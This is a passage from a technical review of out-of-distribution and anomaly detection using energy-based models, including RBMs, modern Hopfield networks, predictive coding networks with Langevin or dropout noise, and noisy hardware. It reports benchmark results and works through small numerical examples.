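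Two possible scores for an input are its free energy and the average energy of its hidden samples. The free energy equals that average minus the entropy of the samples. This is exact for an RBM. In a deep Boltzmann machine, a second hidden layer makes the hidden units depend on one another, so Niimi approximated them by repeatedly updating their probabilities.

| Data and model | Extra entropy for anomalies | AUROC, average energy | AUROC, energy minus entropy |
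|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, restricted | 0.42 | 0.721 | 0.722 |
| Bank, deep | 0.43 | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| Network, restricted | 1.27 | 0.9952 | 0.9949 |
| Network, deep | 1.14 | 0.9949 | 0.9946 |

Anomalies had higher average entropy in every seed and setting, so their samples varied more here. Subtracting the entropy lowers the anomalies' scores, which is why free energy did slightly worse in three of the four rows. But the differences are tiny, and their direction varied in Niimi's preliminary runs on other tables.

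Niimi argues that the entropy effect is general because an unfamiliar input pushes hidden units towards p = 0.5, but the one-unit example is a counterexample. His coding of the data probably matters. It turns each column into a block of bits with exactly one bit on, and puts extreme numbers in the same bin as moderately large ones. No row can then be "stronger" than another, which removes the main cause of saturation.

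The deep machine's energy detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as an autoencoder on the bank data (AUROC 0.713 against 0.731, not a significant difference) and slightly better on the network data. Averaging the two methods' rankings raised AUROC on the bank data to 0.745. The deep machine took about 11 times as long to train as the autoencoder on the bank data, but scoring was faster because it needs no sampling. Niimi chose the layer sizes after comparing five designs on the bank data, where AUROC ranged from 0.608 to 0.737, so the bank result may be somewhat inflated.

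In *Detection of Unknown Anomalies in Streaming Videos with Generative Energy-based Boltzmann Models*, Vu, Nguyen and Phung (2018) took on the harder problem of video, using surveillance footage from three collections in which anomalies include cyclists on a footpath. They cut frames into patches of 12 by 18 pixels at three scales. An RBM with four hidden units grouped similar patches, and a separate RBM with 100 hidden units was trained on each group. To score a patch, the system computed the probabilities of the hidden units, used them to reconstruct the patch, and measured the error. It dropped detections that lasted fewer than ten frames.

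This table gives AUROC for deciding whether a frame contains an anomaly. The streaming version kept training on the test video as it arrived.

| Method | Ped 1 | Ped 2 | Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.603 | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.702 |
| RBMs | 0.648 | 0.767 | 0.749 |
| RBMs, streaming | 0.703 | 0.864 | 0.788 |

The autoencoder was clearly better on two of the three collections. The test also gives little evidence about free energy or spread, since the score is a reconstruction error. However, Vu and colleagues did encounter saturation. On whole frames, hidden probabilities easily collapse to zeros or ones and learning stops, which is partly why they worked with patches. They also found that the system missed distant cyclists because they produced the same hidden patterns as pedestrians.

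An input can have low free energy without resembling the training data. In *Improving Interpretability of Scores in Anomaly Detection Based on Gaussian–Bernoulli Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Sekimoto and Yasuda (2024) trained a continuous RBM only on images of the digit 6. They then used Gibbs sampling at a falling temperature to search for the input with the lowest free energy, and found one with a lower free energy than any training image. This can happen even in a model that fits the data well, because the peak of a density in many dimensions can be far from typical samples. A detector that flags only high free energies would accept this input whatever it looked like.

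Sekimoto and Yasuda also used normal data alone to set a threshold, below which they estimated that 90% of normal free energies lie. They scored the resulting decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. The coefficient was 0.65 for the digit 6, compared with 0.74 at the best possible threshold. For a second model, trained on pictures of coats, it was 0.21, compared with 0.22 at the best possible threshold, so no threshold would have worked well.

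### Modern Hopfield networks

Classic Hopfield networks store few patterns, and only patterns of plus and minus ones. Modern ones can store real-valued vectors, as *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) explains, and their capacity can grow exponentially with the length of the vectors. For OOD detection the stored patterns x_1, ..., x_N are usually feature vectors, which a trained image network computes from its training images. The energy of a new feature vector q, the query, is

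E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·q) + ½ q·q + C

The dot product x_i·q measures how similar the query q is to the pattern x_i, β controls how much the most similar patterns dominate, and C is a constant. The network settles by repeatedly replacing q with a weighted average of the patterns, with weights proportional to exp(β x_i·q).

Let the stored patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 4. Then C is 0.673.

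| Query | Energy at the start | Energy after settling | First term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | −1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.89 |
| (−1, 0) | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| (3, 0) | 2.17 | 0.17 | −3.00 |

The starting energy ranks the queries sensibly, but after settling they all have the same energy, as in the classic network. The query (−1, 0) nearly settles in one step. The last column leaves out the term ½ q·q, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023 when they first used this energy for OOD detection. Without that term, the oversized query (3, 0) looks more familiar than a stored pattern.

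Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, saw the same loss of information on real images. At the start, OOD images had higher energies than CIFAR-10 images, but after four settling steps the two were almost impossible to tell apart. Their remedy is an extra attractor at the origin for OOD inputs. The "Lagrangian" is the function from which they derive the dynamics, and they changed it so that the network checks this condition before each step:

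Σ_i exp(β x_i·q) ≥ γ

If the condition holds, the network settles as usual. If not, the state jumps to the origin. It stays there as long as γ is larger than the number of patterns, because every term of the sum is 1 at the origin. Raising γ makes the detector stricter. With γ = 10 in the example, the sums for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 56 and 36, so both settle normally. The sum for (−1, 0) is about 1, so its state jumps to the origin. The query (3, 0) also passes, with a sum of about 163,000, so the new attractor does not detect inputs that are unusual because they are too large in magnitude.

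Moriai and colleagues tested the method on nine OOD image sets without changing the classifiers' weights. They compared it with softmax confidence, the output energy, the output energy with large activations clipped, and two Hopfield energies. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, for the main methods.

| Network and training data | Softmax confidence | Output energy | Hopfield energy | Rectified Lagrangian |
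|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 34.19 | 15.25 | 7.41 | 5.85 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 37.74 | 14.81 | 6.41 | 5.14 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.65 | 16.79 | 9.70 | 7.47 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.07 | 70.67 | 35.70 | 35.29 |

The gains over the older Hopfield energy are consistent on CIFAR-10, but the lead on CIFAR-100 is 0.41 points, well within the standard deviation of 1.93 between trials.

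These results are not evidence that settling helps, because Moriai and colleagues ran the benchmark without simulating the dynamics. They present this as an advantage, since it adds no computation. The sum at the starting point determines whether the first step goes to the origin, so they only need to threshold that sum. The improvement over the older energy more likely comes from the patterns, which they trained to model the density of the features instead of storing the features directly.

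### Training the features with outliers

A detector that leaves the classifier unchanged can only use the differences that the classifier's features preserve. With the rectified Lagrangian, FPR95 on house numbers was 18.12% for ResNet-18 and 5.19% for ResNet-34, although both networks were trained on the same images. Moriai and colleagues suggest that future work could train the classifier and the Hopfield network together.

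In *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024) trained a network's features with a Hopfield energy, using auxiliary outlier images. They keep one memory of in-distribution features and another of outlier features. An input's score is the log-sum-exp similarity of its features to the first memory minus their similarity to the second. During training, they scale the feature vectors to length one so that a vector's length doesn't affect its similarity to others.

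The network learns little from most outliers because they are easy to recognise, so the method samples those near the boundary more often. Let p be the in-distribution memory's share of the total Σ exp(β x_i·q) over both memories. The method samples each outlier with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the formula for the variance of a binary hidden unit. An outlier with p = 0.5 is about 14 times as likely to appear in training as one with p = 0.982. Alongside the usual classification loss, training uses a second loss that pushes p towards 0 or 1 for both outliers and training images.

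Hofmann and colleagues compared Hopfield Boosting with eight other methods that train on outliers, including Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a ResNet-18, with small ImageNet pictures as outliers and six OOD test sets. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, took outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and used four test sets. Hopfield Boosting had a lower average FPR95 than the best competitor on all three datasets: 0.92% against 2.28% on CIFAR-10, 7.94% against 11.76% on CIFAR-100, and 36.60% against 50.74% on ImageNet. Energy fine-tuning averaged 3.73% on CIFAR-10 and 51.60% on ImageNet, but it did much better than Hopfield Boosting on the texture images in the ImageNet tests (29.67% against 44.59%).

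Most of the improvement over an ordinary classifier comes from training with outliers. Without the outlier loss, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 50.40%. Adding the loss with randomly chosen outliers reduced it to 2.06%, adding a small network for the features reduced it to 1.46%, and choosing outliers near the boundary reduced it to 0.92%.

The test sets also make such small numbers less informative. Almost every method had an FPR95 of 0% on two of the six sets, and Hofmann and colleagues suspect that resizing left artefacts in those images that make them easy to detect. The hardest set was Places365, photographs of scenes, where the nine methods' FPR95 ranged from 4.28% to 21.42%. Many of the scenes that Hopfield Boosting accepted most confidently contained airplanes, horses or cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Yet Moriai and colleagues report 0.28% on Places365 with a ResNet-18 trained without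 outliers. The two groups probably got such different results because they prepared the images differently, so their results are not comparable.

With 50,000 stored patterns in each memory, scoring added only 7.5% to the time of a ResNet-18 run. The overhead is larger in training because the method recalculates the sampling weights of 500,000 outliers after every epoch.

A memory of this size also works differently from the two-pattern example. With vectors of length one and β = 4, the value used for CIFAR-10, a perfect match contributes about 55 to the sum, while 50,000 patterns with zero similarity contribute 50,000 in total. The score therefore depends on how similar the query is to the training images as a whole, and a single close match hardly affects it. If such a network settled, it would tend to end at an average of many patterns. This would be a spurious attractor if the network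 were used as a memory, but it doesn't affect a detector that computes the score before the network settles.

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of outliers determines where the boundary lies, and that some fields have few outliers or none. Their method and energy fine-tuning both accepted a substantial number of outliers from image sets designed to expose weaknesses in OOD detectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method for text that can train with no outliers, a few, or many. The paper gives the example of detecting faults from the sound of industrial machines, where recordings of normal operation are plentiful but faults are too rare to provide a large and varied set of outliers.

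## Predictive coding networks sampled with noise

A predictive coding network is an energy-based network in which each layer predicts the activity of the next. The idea comes from neuroscience, where Rao and Ballard argued in 1999 that the visual cortex learns by reducing errors in its predictions of incoming signals. The earlier example with one hidden unit is the smallest such network.

For layers x_0, ..., x_L with weights W_l and an activation function f, the energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

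E = ½ Σ_l ‖e_l‖², with e_l = x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1})

During settling, each hidden layer moves down the gradient of E:

change in x_l ∝ −e_l + W_{l+1}ᵀ (f′ ⊙ e_{l+1})

where f′ is the slope of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The first term pulls the layer towards the value that the previous layer predicts for it. The second pushes it towards values that would better predict the next layer. In the version that *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) sets out, the hidden layers start at small random values and take a fixed number of such steps.

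Training holds the data fixed while the hidden layers settle, then adjusts the weights to lower the same energy. The change in W_l depends only on the error e_l and the activity x_{l−1}. Backpropagation, the standard training method, instead computes one error at the output and passes it back through every layer.

The chain of predictions can run in either direction. In a generative network, x_0 holds hidden causes and x_L is the image they predict. The energy then includes an extra squared error between x_0 and its usual value μ. In a discriminative network, x_0 is the image and x_L is the label or number that the network should output. The formulas are nearly the same, but noise affects the two networks very differently.

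### Sampling the causes of an image

When an image is clamped at x_L in a generative network, the hidden layers settle into a single explanation of it if there is no noise. *Sample as you Infer* (Zahid, Guo and Fountas, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to each settling step, which turns settling into Langevin dynamics. With this method, called Langevin predictive coding, the hidden layers sample from p(h | x), the distribution over all explanations, apart from the error due to the finite step size.

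Zahid and colleagues compared images generated by networks trained this way with images from variational autoencoders, which train a second network to guess the distribution of the hidden causes in one pass. They measured image quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. After 15 passes through the training data, Langevin predictive coding reached an FID of 39.64 on house numbers and 113.29 on CIFAR-10. The autoencoders reached 44.76 and 145.87 after 50 passes. On faces, the autoencoder did better (82.09 against 97.49). Langevin training took about 7 to 11 times as long in wall-clock time, depending on the variant. The researchers did not test OOD detection.

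To shorten burn-in, Zahid and colleagues trained a second network to guess a good starting state from the image. This network matters for a detector because it learns only from training images. It might guess badly on an unfamiliar image, and the probability of the state would then climb for many steps. They recorded this climb to compare ways of training the second network, but nobody seems to have compared it between familiar and unfamiliar images.

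In *Learning probability distributions of sensory inputs with Monte Carlo predictive coding*, Oliviers, Bogacz and Meulemans (2024) model the brain with almost the same dynamics. They proved that the stationary distribution is p(h | x) when the image is clamped, and that the network generates images from its own model when the image is free. They checked the first result on a network with one hidden unit, a weight of 2, μ = 0.5 and an input of 1. The hidden state settled at 0.5 without noise. When they added noise, it fluctuated around 0.5 and its distribution matched the exact one, which has a variance of 0.2.

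They then trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST and used a linear classifier to read digits from the hidden states. For complete digits, the noisy and noise-free networks agreed. For half-masked digits, the noisy network moved between several possible digits, while the noise-free network settled on one. The noisy network's distribution over digits was also closer to that of a separate, highly accurate classifier. The wider spread reflects ambiguity about the digit, so we can't infer from it whether an unfamiliar object would also widen the spread.

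Noise also changes what the network learns. In the one-unit network with weight W, the minimum energy for an input x is

(x − Wμ)² / (2(1 + W²))

With W = 2 and μ = 0, this is the familiar x²/10. Noise-free training lowers the minimum energy, most easily by making W larger. The true negative log density also includes the term ½ log(1 + W²), which would penalise a larger W, but noise-free training omits it. Oliviers and colleagues found that W grew without limit and the model's variance grew with it. Training on noisy samples prevents this because a larger W amplifies the hidden unit's spread, which raises the average prediction error.

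Such growth would harm a detector based on the minimum energy. The ranking by distance from the mean would stay the same with a single input, but with many inputs the energy would stop responding to deviations, however extreme, in the directions that the large weights cover.

On MNIST, the noisy version had an FID of 60.6, compared with 115.2 for the noise-free version and 45.4 for a model of the same form trained by backpropagation. The negative log-likelihood of test digits was 144.6 for the noisy version, 168.9 for the noise-free version and 126.0 for the backpropagation model, and a better density model has a lower value. Sampling therefore brings the energy closer to a proper density, although backpropagation still did better on both measures.

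The closest that Oliviers and colleagues came to an OOD test was a comparison using whole groups of images. They ran ten trained networks without an image and compared the resulting hidden states with the average distribution of hidden states for digits, noise images and striped gratings. In the first hidden layer, training brought the two distributions closer for digits but not for noise or gratings. This follows from probability theory, because averaging p(h | x) over images from the model gives the model's own distribution of h. A large batch of strange images might be detectable because it breaks this equality. The same test would not work on a single image, since even an ordinary digit produces hidden states that differ from the average.

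### Putting the uncertainty in the weights

The networks above have fixed weights after training, so their samples reflect uncertainty about hidden causes. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a single settled value for each hidden state and learns a probability distribution over the weights. This distribution comes from a family for which the best update, given the settled states, has an exact formula. At test time, a user can draw several sets of weights and compare the network's outputs.

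Like sampling weights, this targets epistemic uncertainty, for the reasons given earlier. Tschantz and colleagues illustrated it with plots of two small artificial regression problems. They also compared it with Bayes by Backprop, an established way to learn distributions over weights, on six tabular datasets of real measurements. Their method had higher log predictive density on four datasets and lower prediction error on five. These scores measure how well a model predicts ordinary test data, not how well its uncertainty separates OOD inputs from normal ones.

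### Leaving the output free

A discriminative network has its input clamped at the start of the chain. During use nobody knows the correct output, so the output y is free, and the noise moves both y and the hidden layer z. With one hidden layer, the stationary distribution at T = 1 is

p(z, y | x) = exp(−½‖z − f(W_1 x)‖² − ½‖y − f(W_2 z)‖²) / Z(x)

The second squared error describes a normal distribution for y centred on f(W_2 z). Its integral over y is the same constant wherever the centre lies. After this integration, only the first squared error is left, and it describes a normal distribution for z centred on f(W_1 x). We can therefore draw an exact sample in two steps:

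z = f(W_1 x) + ε_1, then y = f(W_2 z) + ε_2

where ε_1 and ε_2 are vectors of independent standard normal numbers. This is an ordinary forward pass with Gaussian noise added at each layer. The argument works for any number of layers, starting from the output and integrating one layer at a time. Perski (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning via Predictive Coding*, points out this equivalence. A long Langevin chain with a free output would produce the same samples more slowly.

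It also makes two of the three possible detection signals useless. The energy of a sample is half the sum of the squared noise values, so it has the same distribution for every input, with an average of half the number of free units. The minimum energy is zero for every input, because an ordinary forward pass sets every unit to its predicted value. A noise-free network that starts from this forward pass is already at rest, so it has no settling path to measure. Only the spread can vary with the input, and it does not do so in the first hidden layer.

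Clamping the correct output as well would raise the energy again, because there would then be a real mismatch to account for. This happens during training, but it doesn't help in use, when the network has to predict the output.

### The Leiden experiment

In a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, Perski tested whether this kind of sampling gives useful uncertainty estimates, particularly for OOD inputs. The task was to predict y = x³ plus noise with a variance of 9. He drew 29 points with x between −4 and 4, 20 for training and 9 for testing. The OOD inputs lay between −6 and −4 and between 4 and 6. The network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and he trained it with both backpropagation and predictive coding. Each prediction used 50 noisy passes. He ran each setting with five random seeds, which changed the data split and the initial weights.

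He measured accuracy by mean squared error (MSE) and the quality of the uncertainty by negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a prediction with sample variance s², the NLL is

½ log s² + (error)² / (2s²)

It penalises a network for being confidently wrong or needlessly unsure. Lower is better for both measures. This table gives results for networks with noise added at test time but not during training.

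| Noise at test time | Backpropagation, MSE | Backpropagation, NLL | Predictive coding, MSE | Predictive coding, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | – | 0.084 | – |
| Additive, variance 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0.24 |
| Additive, variance 1 | 0.205 | 1.86 | 0.319 | 2.17 |
| Dropout, half the units off | 0.086 | −0.05 | 0.087 | 0.06 |
| Multiplicative Gaussian, variance 1 | 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.088 | 0.06 |

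The training method made little difference, and dropout had a slightly better NLL than additive noise. But for predictive coding, the gap was 0.18, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.26 for dropout and 0.20 for additive noise, so this is weak evidence that dropout is better.

Training predictive coding networks with dropout improved their accuracy, with an MSE as low as 0.063, but additive and Langevin noise made them less accurate. Additive noise with a variance of only 0.01 raised the MSE to 0.237, Langevin noise on the hidden units raised it to 0.249, and the two together raised it to 0.214. At a variance of 10, the MSE rose to between 0.69 and 0.88. Perski explains that additive noise directly enters the local prediction errors that the weights learn from.

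The Langevin result is not a fair test of Langevin predictive coding. Perski lists one settling step per training update for these experiments, with a step size of 0.01. A single step of that size barely moves a chain from its starting state, so the hidden states could not have been samples from the stationary distribution.

His main result concerns the inputs outside the training range. With additive noise, the predicted uncertainty was just as narrow there as among the training data. With one hidden layer, this is inevitable. Let h be the hidden activations for an input, and let the noise ε have variance σ² in each unit. The output is then

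y = W_2 (h + ε) = W_2 h + W_2 ε

The input affects only the first part, which does not vary between passes. The variance comes from the second part and equals σ²‖W_2‖², the noise variance times the squared length of the output weights. A detector based on this variance would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 for any task and any number of network inputs.

The NLL gave no warning of this, because Perski computed it only on test points within the training range. Such points don't reward a network for being less certain elsewhere. In fact, a constant variance of 0.084 around the noise-free predictive coding network's output would give an NLL of about −0.74, better than any result in the thesis. (Choosing that constant requires knowing the test error.)

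Perski also gave the network a second output, trained to predict the variance directly. It reached an NLL of 0.26 from a single pass, but its uncertainty did not grow outside the training range either. The noise in the data was constant, so predicting a constant variance was correct for the training data.

### Why multiplicative noise behaves differently

For small noise, one rule covers all these cases. Let g be the part of the network after the noisy layer, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each hidden unit. A small disturbance ε changes the output by about Jε, so

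covariance of the outputs ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. If several layers have independent noise, their contributions add up. With additive noise Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, so the spread depends on the input only through J. In Perski's network J is W_2 for every input, and the rule is exact.

With multiplicative noise, Σ itself depends on the input. If each activation h_i is multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and variance σ², the noise in unit i has variance σ²h_i². For one output with weights w_i, the variance becomes

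σ² Σ_i w_i² h_i²

Dropout follows the same formula. If it switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others to keep the average unchanged, then σ² = p/(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5, which explains why Perski's best settings for dropout and multiplicative Gaussian noise performed alike. (At lower settings of the Gaussian noise, his NLL rose about a hundredfold when the listed variance fell tenfold. Those figures are therefore probably standard deviations, which makes no difference at 1.)

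The uncertainty from dropout widened outside Perski's training range because the activations were larger there. A small example shows why this is not the same as recognising unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), with output weights 1 and 2. Its training inputs lie between 0 and 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Input | Hidden activations | Output variance, additive noise | Output variance, multiplicative noise |
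|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | (10, 9) | 0.05 | 4.24 |

Multiplicative noise gives the OOD input 10 a large spread but gives the OOD input −5 none. It also gives 3 a hundred times the variance of 0.5, although both are in-distribution. The spread measures the size of the weighted activations. In Perski's task, the OOD inputs lie at the two ends of the range, where the activations are largest, so size and unfamiliarity coincide. A gap in the middle of the training data would have separated size from unfamiliarity.

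In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained a large predictive-coding-style network on video, then fine-tuned it on sequences in which a white square jumped between four corners with fixed probabilities. The spread over dropout samples increased with the randomness of the next jump. Dropout is often used to approximate uncertainty about the weights, which is epistemic, but here its spread followed the randomness of familiar sequences, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A detector that flagged high spread would therefore have rejected the least predictable familiar sequences.

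Deeper networks could in principle make additive noise work, since the noise then passes through more ReLU units and J can change with the input. Perski's three-layer networks trained well with backpropagation, but the spread still looked flat across the input range. Predictive coding collapsed once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.1. Far from the data, where a ReLU network becomes linear, J stops changing and the spread from additive noise levels off, while the variance from multiplicative noise keeps growing with the square of the input's size.

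The result reversed in ten-layer networks trained with dropout. The networks trained with backpropagation collapsed to a nearly flat prediction, while those trained with predictive coding kept a reasonable fit. Perski attributes this to the local learning rule, since dropout's random masks multiply through the chain of gradients in backpropagation but disturb only one local error in predictive coding. But the predictive coding networks again used a single settling step. They start from a forward pass, so if all layers update at once, the output error reaches only the last hidden layer in that step. Most of the ten layers may therefore have learned very little from the data, which would also make them hard for dropout to disrupt.

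The direction of the chain also affects how to interpret spread, since a high spread can mean low sensitivity in a generative network but high sensitivity in a forward one. In a generative network with one hidden layer, the covariance of the hidden samples is roughly (I + JᵀJ)⁻¹, where J now describes how the hidden units affect the predicted image. High sensitivity reduces the spread of these samples, because small changes in the hidden state would make the prediction worse. For example, a weight of 2 gives a hidden variance of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In a forward network, the same weight turns unit noise in the hidden layer into a variance of 4 at the output.

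The formulas hold for networks of any size, but the measurements come from one curve with 20 training points. Perski judged the OOD behaviour from plots and did not compute a detection score. He used a coarse grid of noise levels, did not tune the learning rate for each method, and had to change the initial weights to get the deep networks to train. He lists most of these limits and does not expect the rankings to be precise. The study does not test a generative network with the unusual input clamped as data, where the energy would be informative.

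### Hardware that supplies the noise

Sampling is slow on ordinary computers. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small noise-free predictive coding network can settle in about 15 steps, while a similar one with Langevin noise needs more than 200. Engineers normally try to suppress the random fluctuations in electronic and optical devices, but several groups use them to generate samples.

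Dalgaty and colleagues propose a predictive coding network with Langevin noise on both the hidden units and the weights. The weights change much more slowly than the units, so a single chain would take a long time to reveal the uncertainty about the weights. They would instead run many chains in parallel and measure how much the chains differ. Their proposed chips would store the weights in analogue memory devices and calculate inside the memory, which avoids moving the weights back and forth at every step.

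This design would combine the kinds of sampling that Oliviers and Tschantz and their colleagues kept separate, and its weight noise could provide the input-dependent signal that hidden-layer noise lacks. It is still a research plan, and although Dalgaty and colleagues expect a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, they have not yet reported measurements of speed or uncertainty.

Some evidence on OOD inputs comes from working devices, though mostly with other kinds of network. In *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks*, Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023) built a heartbeat classifier from 75 arrays of 1,024 memristors, which store a weight as an electrical conductance. Programming a memristor twice gives slightly different conductances, and the team used this variation to store many versions of one network, each with its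 own sample of the weights.

In memristors of this type, the random variation shrinks as the conductance rises, so the average and the spread of a weight are not independent. Bonnet and colleagues stored each weight as the difference between two devices, which allows more combinations of average and spread, and added a term to the training loss that kept the weights within the range the devices could produce. They trained the classifier to recognize nine types of heart rhythm. They used disagreement between the stored versions to separate epistemic uncertainty, which an unknown type should raise, from the aleatoric uncertainty of a noisy recording. The samples come from the weights, so the results are not evidence for using noise in hidden layers.

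The optical processor in *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the noisy forward pass. It encodes activations in light whose intensity fluctuates at random. The standard deviation of the fluctuations is proportional to the average intensity, so the noise is multiplicative, apart from a small fixed contribution from the electronics. The processor can also adjust the noise without changing the average. For the same average, one strong pulse had a standard deviation of 0.47, and nine weaker pulses had 0.29. The processor draws 70.4 billion samples a second.

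A network was trained on the digits 0 to 8, with 9 as the OOD class. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which describes a test of the same design on a photonic prototype, reports that the gap in mutual information between known and unknown digits grew during training. Predictions for known digits were sharply peaked, while those for the unknown digit were spread out. Noise in the activations did distinguish an OOD class here, but the result is easy to overinterpret. A 9 resembles both a 4 and a 7, so noise may switch the network's prediction from one to the other just because the image lies near a decision boundary. An image that resembled no digit might lie far from every boundary and produce no disagreement between samples.

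Other devices draw samples for a calculation done elsewhere. Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, built a circuit of eight coupled cells whose voltages follow a chosen normal distribution. They used it with a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process, a model in which uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. On two crescent-shaped groups of points, the circuit gave high uncertainty away from both groups, and its results agreed fairly well with a digital computer's. The network had already determined where the uncertainty should be high, and the circuit only sampled from the resulting distribution, eight points at a time. The circuit's noise also came from a digital pseudo-random generator rather than from physical fluctuations.

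Several recent projects use device noise but don't test OOD detection. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Bayesian active learning using in-memory computing hardware*, used memristor randomness to learn weights with a Langevin method, so that a robot could learn a skill from few labelled examples. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2026) fed measured magnetic noise into a simulated network that classified CIFAR-10 images. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Enabled Event-Domain Computing for Memristive Neural Hardware*, designed a network whose units fire at random because of device noise. It classified 92.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by a vote over 50 runs, compared with 92.87% for a precise digital version.

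Noise that barely affects accuracy can still make individual predictions vary. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) describes a simulated device that classifies digits from a single noisy run. Its accuracy was 97.25% with thermal noise and 97.70% without. But when each image was run 1,000 times, the device classified 13.2% of these ordinary test digits correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, with an average success rate of 82.6% on those digits. A detector that rejected every image whose predictions varied between runs would reject at least 13.2% of normal inputs, well above the 5% that FPR95 allows.

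## Dropout samples inside hidden layers

Dropout is a convenient source of noise because many networks already contain it. During training, it switches each unit off with probability p and scales up the rest. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but a detector leaves it on. The detector runs the same input many times, each time with a new random mask (the list of units that stay on), and compares the runs.

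### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Each mask is equivalent to a different setting of the network's weights. Gal and Ghahramani used this in 2016 to give dropout a Bayesian interpretation, which Andre Nguyen and colleagues summarise. The exact distribution over a large network's weights is infeasible to compute, so variational inference fits a simpler distribution as closely to it as possible. With dropout, the simpler distribution contains only masked versions of one trained network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that if dropout comes before every weight layer, ordinary training performs variational inference for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes. Each run with dropout left on then uses weights sampled from the simpler distribution.

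The approximation is rough because all the masked networks come from one set of trained weights, so the samples leave out other weights that would fit the training data equally well. The amount of noise is also questionable if the user fixes p in advance. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the formula for dropout's output variance, σ² Σ w_i² h_i² with σ² = p/(1 − p), doesn't include the number of training examples. Two networks with similar weights and activations therefore have a similar spread, even if one was trained on a thousand times as much data.

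Two separately trained networks may use their hidden units for quite different features, which would make the distance between their hidden vectors meaningless. Masked copies of one network share the same units and trained weights, so Nguyen and colleagues expect their hidden vectors to be comparable.

Repeated runs on one input produce a set of hidden vectors at each layer. Nguyen and colleagues used 32 runs with p = 0.1 and took the largest distance among the 496 pairs of vectors at each layer. This gives one number per layer, and the detector needs no stored training data. The largest distance tends to grow with the number of runs, so every input must have the same number of runs. Masks in early layers also affect later ones, so the variation among a deep layer's vectors includes noise from every mask applied up to that point.

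### Letters with tighter clouds than digits

A wide cloud of hidden vectors seems a natural sign of an unfamiliar input. Terhörst and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to judge face photographs, rating a photograph as good if its hidden vectors stayed close together under dropout. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points.

Andre Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet5, a small convolutional network, with dropout before each layer. They trained it on MNIST digits and used notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, as OOD data. The table describes the clouds in the last layer.

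| Training | Digit accuracy | Distance | Inputs with wider clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 98.85% | Euclidean | Digits |
| 100 epochs | 98.82% | Euclidean | Letters, with much overlap |
| 100 epochs, spectral normalisation | 99.27% | Euclidean | Digits |
| 10 epochs | 98.85% | Cosine | Letters |

After ten epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on digits had levelled off, but the clouds for letters were tighter than those for digits, so a detector that flagged wide clouds would have rejected digits first. Ninety more epochs partly reversed the order without improving accuracy. Anyone relying on cloud width would therefore need some way other than accuracy on digits to decide when to stop training.

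Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which limits how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. It made the clouds behave consistently even over long training, but the letters' clouds were again tighter.

### Length and direction

The reversal comes from the lengths of the vectors. For two vectors u and v with an angle θ between them, the squared Euclidean distance is

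‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

If u and v both have length 10 and are 60 degrees apart, their squared Euclidean distance is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, so they are 10 apart. Two vectors of length 2 at the same angle are 2 apart. Cosine distance, defined as 1 − cos θ, is 0.5 for both pairs.

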